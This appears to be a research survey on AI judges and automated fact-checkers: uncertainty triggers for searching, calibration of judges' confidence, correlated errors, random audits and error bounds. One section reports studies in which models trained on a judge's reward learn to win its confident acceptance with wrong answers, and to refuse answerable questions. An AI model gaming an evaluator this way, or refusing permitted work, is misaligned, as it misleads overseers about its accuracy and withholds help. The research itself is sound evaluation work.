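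The executable checks also predicted human preferences at close to chance level, with an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.57 in every field except patents, where the result had another explanation. This is only weak evidence that the qualities that are easy to certify differ from the ones people value, because published articles, for example, have already passed an editor's checks, which leaves few errors for a program to find.

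An AI judge can check more than these programs can, because it can search the web and read what it finds. But its result depends on how well it reads, so e is higher than for a pass/fail test.

### What a sceptical panel upholds

Reviewing models can favour errors that are easy to prove. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 medical notes that three commercial AI products had written from the same 142 consultations. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for possible errors and kept the 5,898 it considered important enough. A panel of two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then compared each one with the transcript, under instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to. A third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618, or 10.5%.

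| Candidate error | Candidates | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

One note listed a patient's paracetamol as 500 mg up to four times a day, when the patient could take up to two 500 mg tablets each time. A model can settle that by comparing two numbers. But to uphold a claim that a note omitted something, it has to decide what the note should have contained, and there is usually a defensible reason to leave a detail out.

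How easily an error can be checked does not show how much it matters. In another consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. That omission could do as much harm as a wrong dose. Among the errors it upheld, the panel rated 52 of 53 missing diagnoses as highly important, but only 2 of 44 invented calendar dates.

The gap between doses and omissions may also exist because the omission candidates were weaker to begin with. Among candidates that the panel rated highly important, it upheld 15.3% of omissions and 15.7% of all types, so the low overall rate for omissions partly reflects its view that most of the missing details were minor. The panel may have been too strict. Two clinicians reviewed 13 candidates of various types that it had rated important but rejected, and they considered all 13 genuine errors.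 But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in these reviews, so they may have tended to agree with any flag.

The instruction to reject also has a large effect on how many candidates the judge upholds. Fox and colleagues gave 1,295 of the candidates to Claude Opus 5 again and asked it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It upheld 79.0%, compared with 9.3% under the strict instruction. Across types of error, the rates ranged from 63.0% to 94.3%, compared with 2.8% to 30.8% for the same sample under the strict instruction. Telling a judge to report only what it can prove therefore also affects which kinds of error it reports.

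A companion study by the same team, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of weak candidates by using notes with known errors. The researchers took a correct note, made a copy with one error, and tested whether a judge gave the copy a lower score. Across eight designs, the judges scored the copy lower in 79% to 94% of cases when content was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

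The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, instead of asking what the note left out. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct notes, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Whether a judge can check something thus depends partly on how it frames the question, so a developer can sometimes improve checkability without a better tool.

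### Importance and risk as separate factors

Human fact-checkers can't check everything either. Sehat, Li and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 professionals from 15 countries for *Misinformation as a Harm*, and all of them gave priority to claims that could lead to physical harm, such as false claims about vaccines or rumours that could provoke an attack. They also avoided some conspiracy theories because nobody could check them. In *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), an editor names three criteria: how far a claim has spread, how severe its consequences could be, and who is amplifying it.

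These criteria mostly concern the harm a claim could do to people, and give less weight to doubt. But fact-checkers usually choose among claims that somebody already disputes, so they have applied a rough test of need before they consider harm. Their choices are also fairly informal. Sehat and colleagues found that most fact-checkers relied on their own judgement and discussion with colleagues.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, use a more explicit procedure. They wanted experts to check claims in long AI-written research reports, where one report can contain hundreds of claims and one claim can take hours. They chose the claims in two steps:

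1. Each claim gets an importance score from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (essential to the report's main conclusion), and each score has a quota. In their example, 40% of the sample comes from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3, 5% from level 2 and none from level 1.
2. Within each level, the sampling favours claims that an automatic fact-checker considers unsupported. A supported claim has a weight of 1 and an unsupported one a weight of ρ, which is greater than 1.

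For a sample of 40 claims, the quotas are 16, 14, 8, 2 and 0. Suppose one level has ten claims, the automatic fact-checker labels two of them unsupported, and ρ is 3. The weights add up to 14, so each unsupported claim has a 21% chance of being drawn first, and each supported claim a 7% chance.

Importance and risk roughly correspond to L and u in the checking rule, but both differ from what a judge would need. Importance here means how much the report's argument depends on the claim, so a wrong drug dose in a background paragraph would get a low score. Risk comes from a fact-checker's verdict after checking the claim, whereas a trigger has to estimate risk before any check. The procedure has no equivalent of e, except that it sets aside sentences nobody could verify, such as opinions and plans for future work.

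### The unmeasured link

No published study seems to compare a model's uncertainty about its verdicts with labels for whether the claims are checkable or important. Systems that use their searches on the least certain claims depend on uncertainty being linked to these properties, at least when claims differ in checkability or importance.

The closest work measures a model's confidence that a claim is worth checking, whereas an uncertainty trigger uses the model's confidence that the claim is true. A model could be 95% confident that a claim about a vaccine deserves a check and 99% confident that the claim is true. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) has models score their confidence that a claim is check-worthy, then adjusts the scores using a small set of human labels. Majer and Šnajder use a similar score to rank claims for checking.

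A dataset that could measure the link would start with a sample of claims from real AI answers, including the ones that judges find easy. It would record four things about each claim:

- several judges' verdicts and confidence before any check;
- their verdicts after a check with a fixed set of tools;
- the correct verdict;
- the harm a wrong verdict would do, as rated by people who don't know the judges' confidence.

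The first three would give u and e for groups of similar claims, and the fourth would give an estimate of L. The harm ratings would need a written guide. In the companion study on medical notes, two models that graded the importance of the same details without a guide had a kappa of only 0.18. Two other models that used a written guide on a different set of details had a kappa of 0.66.

The correct verdicts would be harder to get. In the study by Huang and colleagues, experts working alone judged 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly, and they reached 90.9% only after reviewing several rounds of AI verdicts and evidence. Claims that no tool can settle are a particular problem, because the researchers usually can't settle them either. One solution would be to ask volunteers for true and false statements about their own lives, such as "my dog barked", because the volunteers would know which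 were true and the judge would have no way to find out.

The claims that Huang and colleagues collected would be a useful starting point because they come with importance scores, expert verdicts and the experts' stated confidence. A researcher could add judges' confidence and their verdicts before and after a search. The sample contains too many likely errors to represent ordinary reports, but anyone who knows the sampling weights can correct for that. The sample would still need harm ratings and more claims that can't be checked.

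With such data, a researcher could compare the total gain from checking the claims a judge ranks highest by u alone with the gain from checking the same number ranked highest by L(u − e). The comparison should also be made within each subject. If judges are less sure about medicine than about entertainment, uncertainty will seem to rise with the stakes across the whole dataset, even if it is no higher for dangerous medical errors than for trivial ones.

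## How well judges' confidence matches their accuracy

Most of the evidence on triggers comes from models that answer questions. A judge instead assesses an answer it is given, which may be persuasive even when it is wrong. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models verify answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a verification error were 56 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right. At those odds, a verifier that rejected 2% of right answers would accept about 53% of wrong ones. Results on answering therefore may not carry over to judging, but several researchers have measured judges' confidence directly.

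### Stated confidence against accuracy

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 350 JudgeBench pairs, each with one right and one subtly wrong answer. Each judge picked an answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The two most accurate judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were right on about 77% of pairs and had an expected calibration error of 0.12. GPT-4o was right on half the pairs and had a calibration error of 0.39. That error rose to 0.47 when its confidence was taken from ten repeated verdicts, and to 0.45 when it was taken from token probabilities.

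Confident verdicts matter most for a trigger. The table gives results for verdicts within ten points of either end of the confidence scale. Because these judges are so overconfident, nearly all of those verdicts presumably have confidence above 90.

| Judge | Right overall | Calibration error | Verdicts in the band | Right within the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.26 | 38.0% | 83.5% |
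| R1-Distill-Llama | 59.7% | 0.31 | 59.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 0.47 | 43.1% | 53.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 0.74 | 88.9% | 19.6% |

Small changes in the cutoff had large effects. Lowering it from 90 to 85 raised the share of GPT-4.1's verdicts that met it from 38% to 74%, but the added verdicts were right only about 54% of the time. A developer who made this change to save on searches would have skipped checks on verdicts that were little better than chance.

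Tian and colleagues propose a measure for such bands, the TH-Score:

(e^(a − 0.5) − 1) × s,

where a is accuracy within the band and s is the share of verdicts in it. It is zero when the judge does no better than guessing. (The published scores are about half what this formula gives, which doesn't affect comparisons between judges.) The score is a poor guide for setting a trigger, because a larger share can hide a fall in accuracy. When the band widened, GPT-4.1's score rose from 7.55 to 7.88 although its accuracy within the band fell from 83% to 69%.

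The size of the overconfidence is less certain than its existence. Guessing would get half the pairs right, yet Mistral Nemo got 20% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39%. Tian and colleagues don't explain this. They may have counted unreadable replies as wrong, which would lower accuracy without lowering confidence. In a separate study, *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters was still overconfident, but much less so. It got 64% of JudgeBench pairs right and had a calibration error of 0.145.

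These judges are also old by now, but newer models are not always better calibrated, at least when they answer questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found this in a test of 15 frontier models, where the most accurate model was also not the best calibrated.

### Combining several judges

As a remedy, Tian and colleagues propose a "fuser", a model that reads several judges' verdicts, confidence scores and explanations before giving its own verdict. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and the calibration error fell from 0.12 to 0.06. A majority vote reached 80.0% accuracy. The fuser overruled the majority on 46 pairs and was right on 34 of them.

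Accuracy depends heavily on which model is the fuser. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 49.7% even when it read the other judges' explanations, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 76.9% to 68.6%. Using a fuser to decide whether to search also takes a lot of compute, because every other judge has to run first.

Agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it looks if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

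n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench, an easier benchmark. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judgments from weaker open models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5.

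Correlated errors limit a trigger that searches only when judges disagree. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. The second judge would then share about 60% of the first judge's mistakes, and none of those would trigger a search. Adding five weaker judges to a panel of six frontier models raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate, at 93.3%.

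### Reading confidence from a judge's internal state

Radharapu and colleagues tried to improve the confidence scores from a single judge. They told each judge to voice any doubts as it reasoned, then recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token. They trained a linear probe to predict from these activations whether the verdict was right, using 4,000 verdicts with known answers and penalising the squared gap between prediction and outcome. The table shows calibration errors for two of the eight judges on benchmarks the probe hadn't seen.

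| Judge and benchmark | Judge's accuracy | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 64% | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 80% | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 89% | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 94% | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

On JudgeBench, the probe had the lowest error for seven of the eight judges and used about a tenth of the compute needed to sample ten verdicts. On RewardBench, it did worse than stated confidence for all eight. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probe's caution. Its lower scores fit harder material, while the judges state high confidence on nearly everything, which fits an easy benchmark where they are nearly always right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found a related pattern across a range of tests,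 with the greatest overconfidence on hard ones and underconfidence on easy ones. A trigger that used the probe on easy cases would run needless checks, which is usually less harmful than missing errors.

A more serious weakness is that the probe was poor at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones on JudgeBench. Its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across the seven judges tested, and the AUROC of the judges' stated confidence ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. For Llama 70B, the probe had a low calibration error of 0.077 but an AUROC of only 0.58, so its scores were about right on average but little help in identifying which verdicts were wrong. By contrast, the probe that predicted the need for a tool on When2Tool had an AUROC of at least 0.89. JudgeBench pairs are hard by design, so ordinary verdicts may be easier to rank, but a trigger that works for answers may not work for verdicts.

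Like SeaKR, the probe needs access to the model's internal state, as well as a set of verdicts with known answers. If the developer retrains the judge, the probe may need retraining too.

### Whether a correction holds on a new subject

A developer can correct an overconfident judge by fitting a curve from its confidence scores to its actual accuracy, but a curve fitted on one subject may be wrong for another. Suppose a judge's verdicts at 90% confidence are right 80% of the time in history and 60% of the time in chemistry. A curve fitted on history would convert 90% to 80%, which implies a 20% chance of error. If the system checks only verdicts whose estimated chance of error exceeds 25%, these chemistry verdicts will go unchecked even though 40% of them are wrong.

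*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested how often this happens across 13 judges and eight domains, such as school mathematics, code and reading comprehension. Each judge gave a probability that an answer was correct. Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction to 24 answers in one domain and applied it to 24 answers in another, for a total of 1,176 combinations. They measured the result with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The table covers the 448 combinations in the main test, where the Brier score averaged 0.414 before correction.

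| Correction | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Combinations made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter curve | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| One-parameter curve | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| One-parameter curve | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| One-parameter curve | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

A correction based on sixteen labelled answers from the new domain helped more, and did less harm, than one taken from another domain. But even the best result, about 0.243, is hardly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by reporting 50% every time, so much of the gain may come from pulling extreme scores towards the middle.

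Corrections borrowed from another domain did more harm to better judges. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the borrowed two-parameter curve made 55% of combinations worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model, the borrowed curve raised the average Brier score by 0.052, while the same kind of curve fitted to 16 answers from the new domain lowered it by 0.052.

A correction curve fitted on other domains can also change how many cases a system sends for review. With a cutoff of 0.5, one such curve cut the share of answers accepted without review from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty for errors and reviews rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

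Neither the judge's scores nor a change in its accuracy reliably predicts when a curve borrowed from another domain will do harm. The difference in accuracy between two domains correlated only weakly with that harm (0.25 for one set of answers and 0.09 for another). Afrin and Shihab also prove that unlabelled cases alone can't guarantee a good correction. A judge might give identical scores in two domains but be right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any single corrected score would then be off by at least 25 points in one of them.

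Most of these judges were small, and all of them saw a reference answer, which a judge deciding whether to search usually lacks. Each test had only 24 answers, so the individual results are noisy. But the need for labelled cases doesn't depend on these details, and a judge given new subjects every day will often have no labelled cases for them.

### Errors that the trigger never checks

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, and the system doesn't check the 800 that are above the confidence threshold. The judge states a 5% chance of error for these, but 15% are wrong. The developer expects 40 wrong verdicts to pass unchecked, but 120 do.

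The false estimate also makes checking seem to lose money. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 20, a check costs 1, and 3% of verdicts are still wrong after a check. At the stated error rate of 5%, the checking rule gives an expected gain of 20 × (0.05 − 0.03) − 1 = −0.6 per check. At the actual rate of 15%, the gain is 20 × (0.15 − 0.03) − 1 = 1.4 per check, or 1,120 over the 800 verdicts.

The system's records would not show this, because it checks only the other 200 verdicts, and errors found there are not direct evidence about the 800. Such confident errors are common when frontier models answer questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six labs stated a confidence of about 80 or more for 120 of their 167 wrong answers, so a trigger with a cutoff of 80 would have caught only 47.

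The developer can solve this by checking a random sample of the confident verdicts. In a 5% sample of the 800, or 40 verdicts, about six will be wrong at the actual error rate. Each sampled verdict represents 20, so the developer would estimate 120 errors among the 800. If the true error rate were 5%, a sample of 40 would contain six or more errors only about 1% of the time, so even this small sample would be strong evidence that the rate is higher.

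*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses random checks to adjust the threshold automatically. The system reviews every decision below the threshold and a random share γ of those above it. The developer sets α, the share of all errors they are willing to miss. When a random check finds an error, the threshold rises by (1 − γ − α)/γ steps, and when a review below the threshold finds one, it falls by α steps. With γ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the threshold rises by 17 steps or falls by 0.1. The large rise compensates for the confident errors that the random checks miss. The method can control the share of missed errors without calibrated confidence.

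The test used 7,040 AI responses to harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge and its confidence taken from eight repeated verdicts. The share of unsafe responses that escaped review stayed close to the target. On a second set, which included attacks designed to fool automated judges, two of the three versions tested slightly exceeded it. The method assumes that a review always finds the truth, but a web search doesn't always do so, and random searches would miss any error that the search results support.

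### Training a model to please the judge

A judge's confident errors may become more common if developers use its verdicts to train another model, because training rewards whatever the judge accepts. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics, using a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, the share of wrong answers scoring above a confidence threshold fixed before training ranged from 16% to 56% at the start and from 47% to 99% after 100 to 150 training steps. The models' accuracy on new problems hardly rose, and under weaker judges it fell.

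One trained model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Every earlier step was right, and the judge gave the answer a 0.82 probability of being correct. Wang had calibrated the judges on answers from before training, so the answers after training were in effect a new domain for them. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found the same effect in a model that judged its own answers. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. When three judges from different model families had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Rewarding correct answers instead of accepted ones did not cause this inflation. Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller when it could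 reason. Making the judge work out its own answer before comparing it with the one under judgment cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%.

Training can also pass on a judge's doubts to the model being trained. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models learned to refuse questions they could answer, because the judge had doubted answers of that kind.

None of these judges could search, so the effect on a trigger is inferred rather than measured. Training favours wrong answers that the judge confidently accepts, so a growing share of errors should fall among the verdicts that never trigger a check. Random checks could counter this if the developer penalised the errors they found. Suppose an accepted answer receives a reward of 1 and the system checks 5% of confident verdicts. A convincing wrong answer then receives that reward 95% of the time, so the penalty would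 have to exceed 0.95/0.05 = 19 to make the average reward for such answers negative.

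## Judges and fact-checkers that search only when unsure

A few systems measure the uncertainty of an AI judge or automated fact-checker and let it use a search engine when that uncertainty is high. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by Badshah and colleagues, describes the system closest to an AI judge with an uncertainty trigger, which also has a mathematical limit on its errors.

### Setting the two thresholds

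The judge reads a question and another model's answer, without a reference answer, and outputs "True" or "False" with a brief explanation. Its uncertainty is the entropy of the one-word verdict, which is 0.69 when "True" and "False" are equally likely and 0.33 when one of them has a probability of 90%.

The judge searches if this score is above one threshold and abstains if its score after the search is above a second threshold. The search adds the titles and short extracts of the top three results to the prompt.

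Badshah and colleagues choose the thresholds from cases with known answers:

1. The judge gives a verdict on every case both with and without a search.
2. For each pair of thresholds, a program counts how many verdicts the judge would give and how many of those would be wrong.
3. The program turns these counts into an upper limit on the true error rate, using the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to bound a proportion. The true rate is below the limit with 95% confidence.
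4. Of the pairs whose limit is no higher than the target, it picks the one that gives the most verdicts.

The limit is further above the error rate when there are fewer cases. If 800 verdicts contain 140 errors, the error rate is 17.5% and the limit is 19.9%, which meets a target of 20%. If 80 verdicts contain 14 errors, the error rate is the same but the limit is 26%, so that pair of thresholds fails.

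This procedure maximizes the number of verdicts within the error target without counting the cost of searches, so saving money is never a reason to skip one.

### What searching added

The tests used four small judges and 2,000 questions from each of four sets. The table shows the results for one of the judges, Qwen3-8B, with an error target of 20%. Qwen3-8B judged answers from a copy of itself and from the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

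| Answers from | Questions | Verdicts right from memory | Verdicts right after search | Coverage, memory only | Coverage with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 71% | 84% | 59% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Open | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 44% | 88% | 3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 58% | 76% | 5% | 74% |
| Llama 70B | TriviaQA | 78% | 81% | 82% | 99% |
| Llama 70B | NQ-Open | 63% | 71% | 22% | 47% |
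| Llama 70B | PopQA | 61% | 77% | 8% | 48% |
| Llama 70B | HotpotQA | 65% | 69% | 27% | 47% |

On NQ-Open, the judge could give verdicts on only 7% of Qwen3-8B's answers from memory while meeting the target, compared with 82% when it could search. Across the tests, most of the verdicts it gave came after a search. The gains were smaller for the larger model's answers, probably because that model's mistakes are harder to spot.

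At a stricter target error rate of 5%, the same judge gave a verdict on only 12% of Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA answers and on almost none from the other three sets. Most people would want an error rate well below 5% for drug doses.

The search results explain only part of the gain. In one control, Badshah and colleagues gave the judge the second-verdict prompt with the space for search results left empty. Coverage on HotpotQA was 57%, compared with 5% from memory and 74% with real results, so about three-quarters of the rise occurred without any search results. (They report 7% or less for the controls without retrieval, overlooking this one.) The second prompt has the judge check whether search results support the answer, and a judge that sees none may be more likely to reject it.

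Replacing entropy with a better measure of doubt, a score from a copy of the judge trained to predict its own errors, also raised coverage on HotpotQA from 4% to 44% at a 10% target. More search results did not help. For Llama 70B's answers on PopQA, coverage fell from 48% with three results to 36% with nine.

### Compared with a judge that always searches

The study doesn't include a judge that always searches, but its accuracy figures allow a rough comparison. After a search, the Qwen3-8B judge misjudged 16% of Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA answers and 12% of its PopQA answers. If it had searched every time, it would have met the 20% error target on both sets with full coverage and no uncertainty trigger. On NQ-Open, it would have misjudged 21% of answers, just over the target.

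The trigger therefore helps mainly by saving searches, and the number saved varied widely. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of its verdicts from memory. Its error rate on Qwen3-8B's answers was 14%, the same as if it had searched for every answer. Qwen3-4B settled only 9% from memory, and on NQ-Open and HotpotQA all four judges relied mostly on searches.

Systems that always search include SAGE and an older fact-checker called SAFE, which splits a long text into single claims and looks for evidence on each. As in the theme-song example, such systems can catch confident errors that a judge searching only when unsure would leave unchecked.

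Always searching is expensive when a text contains many claims. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that checking an article written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs 17.9 cents, about 13 times as much as writing it. Of that, 11.5 cents goes to searches, which at 2.5 cents each means between four and five per article. A trigger that skipped half the searches would cut the total by about a third, and by somewhat more if the fact-checker also had less to read.

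Filtering out claims that can't be checked also saves searches. *VERISCORE* (2024) points out that SAFE treats every claim as verifiable, although long answers also contain sentences such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape". VERISCORE extracts and searches for only the verifiable claims. This filter doesn't use the model's uncertainty, so a system could apply it first and an uncertainty trigger afterwards.

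### What the error bound covers

The bound applies to the average over all of a judge's verdicts, so errors can be concentrated where they do the most harm. A judge that gives 900 verdicts on obscure dates and 100 on drug doses could be wrong about 140 of the dates and 60 of the doses and still have an overall error rate of 20%.

A developer could set separate thresholds for doses, but only with enough labelled doses. If the judge makes no errors in n labelled verdicts, the Clopper-Pearson limit is

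1 − 0.05^(1/n).

It takes 59 verdicts for this to drop below 5% and 299 for it to drop below 1%. The highest-stakes claims therefore need the most labelled cases, but those claims may also be the rarest.

The bound also depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones. Badshah and colleagues state that a developer must recalibrate after changing the task, the judge or the model that writes the answers. In a training run, every update changes the model that writes the answers, so the bound would soon stop applying.

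The system also coped well with changes in search results. About three months after the first searches, the researchers repeated them for TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The old and new top-three lists overlapped by an average of only 47% for TriviaQA and 40% for HotpotQA. With the old thresholds, the average error rate stayed below every target, and coverage changed by no more than six points.

The guarantee holds only for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the program uses the same labelled cases to pick the best of up to a million pairs (1,000 values for each threshold), and some pairs will look good by luck. A strict correction divides the 5% chance of failure among all the pairs. With this correction, coverage at the 20% target falls from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open, from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 100% to 93% on TriviaQA, and stays at 100% on PopQA. The rise from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open therefore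 has no strict guarantee.

Badshah and colleagues reply that the correction is far too strict, because neighbouring pairs of thresholds accept nearly the same verdicts. This is a fair point, and in their tests the average error rate over 100 random splits of the data never exceeded the target. But the bound is meant to guarantee that at least 95% of splits stay under the target, and an average error rate of 18% doesn't show that 95% of splits were under a 20% target.

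The bound also depends on the accuracy of the labels. To decide which answers were correct, the researchers had another language model compare them with reference answers. When they required an exact match instead, coverage for the Qwen3-14B judge on NQ-Open fell from 81% to 11%. Exact matching is probably too strict, but if the labelling model makes mistakes, a judge that agrees with it in 80% of cases may be wrong more than 20% of the time.

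### A second measure of doubt

Some fact-checking systems let the model decide whether to search. In *FIRE* (2024), a model reads a claim and either gives a verdict or writes a search query. If it searches, it repeats this step with the new evidence until it gives a verdict or reaches a limit.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a fact-checking system that searches once for every claim and lets the model ask for a second search. The model asked for one on 16 of 63 general claims and 17 of 55 climate claims. Compared with a single search, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on the general claims (six more correct) and fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on the climate claims (two fewer). With evidence chosen by human annotators, accuracy was 87.3% on the general claims and 70.9% on the climate claims. The quality of the evidence therefore affected accuracy much more than letting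 the model decide when to search again.

Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, replaced the model's own decision with two scores. Certainty is the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false". To measure consistency, the model writes some explanations assuming the claim is true and others assuming it is false, and a smaller model estimates how much they contradict each other. For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the correct capital names Canberra under both assumptions, so its consistency is high.

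The two scores lead to four responses:

| Certainty | Consistency | Response |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answer from memory |
| High | Low | Search for the point on which the explanations disagree most |
| Low | High | Ask the model what it is missing, then search for that |
| Low | Low | Search repeatedly, reviewing the evidence each time |

The gain over an uncertainty trigger is in the second row, where a model has high confidence in its verdict but can't support it consistently. An entropy trigger would not flag that verdict. A well-learned misconception would still pass, because the model would support it under both assumptions.

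The certainty score makes some doubtful verdicts look certain because it is set to 1 if the two most probable tokens both mean "true". For example, if "True" has a probability of 0.35, "true" 0.33 and "False" 0.32, the score is 1, although the gap between the combined probability of the two "true" tokens and that of "False" is only 0.36.

The combined score was better calibrated than stated confidence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims from SciFact, the calibration error fell from 0.235 to 0.129. The next table gives the average F1 for true and false claims for three systems using GPT-4o. For each kind of claim, F1 combines the share of those claims that a system finds with the share of its labels of that kind that are right.

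| System | When it searches | SciFact | FELM-WK | HoVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Every claim | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| FIRE | When the model asks | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Certainty and consistency | By the two scores | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The biggest gain was on HoVER, where a claim combines facts from several pages. But Wang and colleagues also changed how their system searches, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from deciding better when to search. Neither score includes any information about the search engine or the stakes.

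### Estimating what another search will bring

The benefit of a search is harder to predict than the need for one. Dong, Li and colleagues (2027), in *Stop or Clarify?*, estimate it from experience. Their fact-checker searches once for every claim and then searches again if

risk + gain − 0.10 > 0.56.

Risk is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the model's uncertainty, how well the evidence covers the claim and whether the passages conflict. Gain is the average result of searching again in the 20 most similar earlier cases. Each result is the fall in risk plus the improvement in the evidence, minus a penalty of 0.10. At a risk of 0.5, the fact-checker searches again if similar searches averaged 0.2 before the penalty, because risk and gain then add up to 0.6. It stops if they averaged 0.05, because the total is then 0.45.

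The fact-checker gets no feedback on whether its verdicts were right, so its estimate of gain is based only on how much more settled a case looked after the search. This measure was still somewhat informative. In 600 cases where the fact-checker searched again, accuracy rose by 14 points in the 20% of cases with the highest measured gain and fell by 4 points in the 20% with the lowest.

Unlike the checking rule, the formula adds risk to gain, even though the gain from a check already depends on the risk of error. A search that changes nothing has a gain of −0.10. At a risk of 0.8, the fact-checker could keep searching for evidence about the neighbour's dog until it ran out of budget, even if every similar search had changed nothing, because 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 is above 0.56.

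On SciFact, accuracy was 60.7% when the decision used risk alone, 65.0% with gain alone and 71.3% with both. Taken at face value, the estimate of gain adds more than ten points to uncertainty. But several details make that hard to accept:

- The full system averaged 1.00 further searches per claim on SciFact, so it was hardly choosing between claims.
- A version that made only 0.03 further searches per claim still reached 70.7%. Other parts of the system can also change a verdict, and they may explain much of the gain.
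- The counts of right and wrong verdicts before and after the further search imply a final accuracy of 65.7%, not 71.3%.

The system also beat the best of the other methods by 4.6 points on SciFact, though this gain was not statistically significant, and by a significant 2.1 and 3.1 points on two larger sets. On FEVER, the largest set, it searched more selectively, making 0.64 further searches per claim.

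Training can also teach a model when to stop searching. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (*OpenFC*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose each step of a fact-check, with rewards that depend on the search budget. It averaged 70.4% on six benchmarks, the highest of the methods they tested, but this average doesn't separate the effect of better stopping from that of better searching.

### Paying for a strong check

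A judge may have a cheap check that is often wrong and a strong one that costs more, such as a human expert. Kiyani and colleagues proved that the best policy sets two thresholds on the cheap check's score and uses the strong check only when the score falls between them. This policy requires the score to be calibrated. The same researchers also built a method that needs no calibration, because it adjusts both thresholds as results come in. Like the random audits of Gibbs and colleagues, it sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong check.

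The developer sets separate limits for the share of wrong answers the system accepts and the share of right answers it rejects. This is useful when one kind of mistake is worse, as with a judge that screens medical answers. With a single target for all errors, like the one in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the developer can't set a stricter limit for the worse kind.

In one test, a language model solved small sudoku puzzles one digit at a time, and a single wrong digit could ruin the puzzle. The table shows the results for different limits on both kinds of error.

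| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
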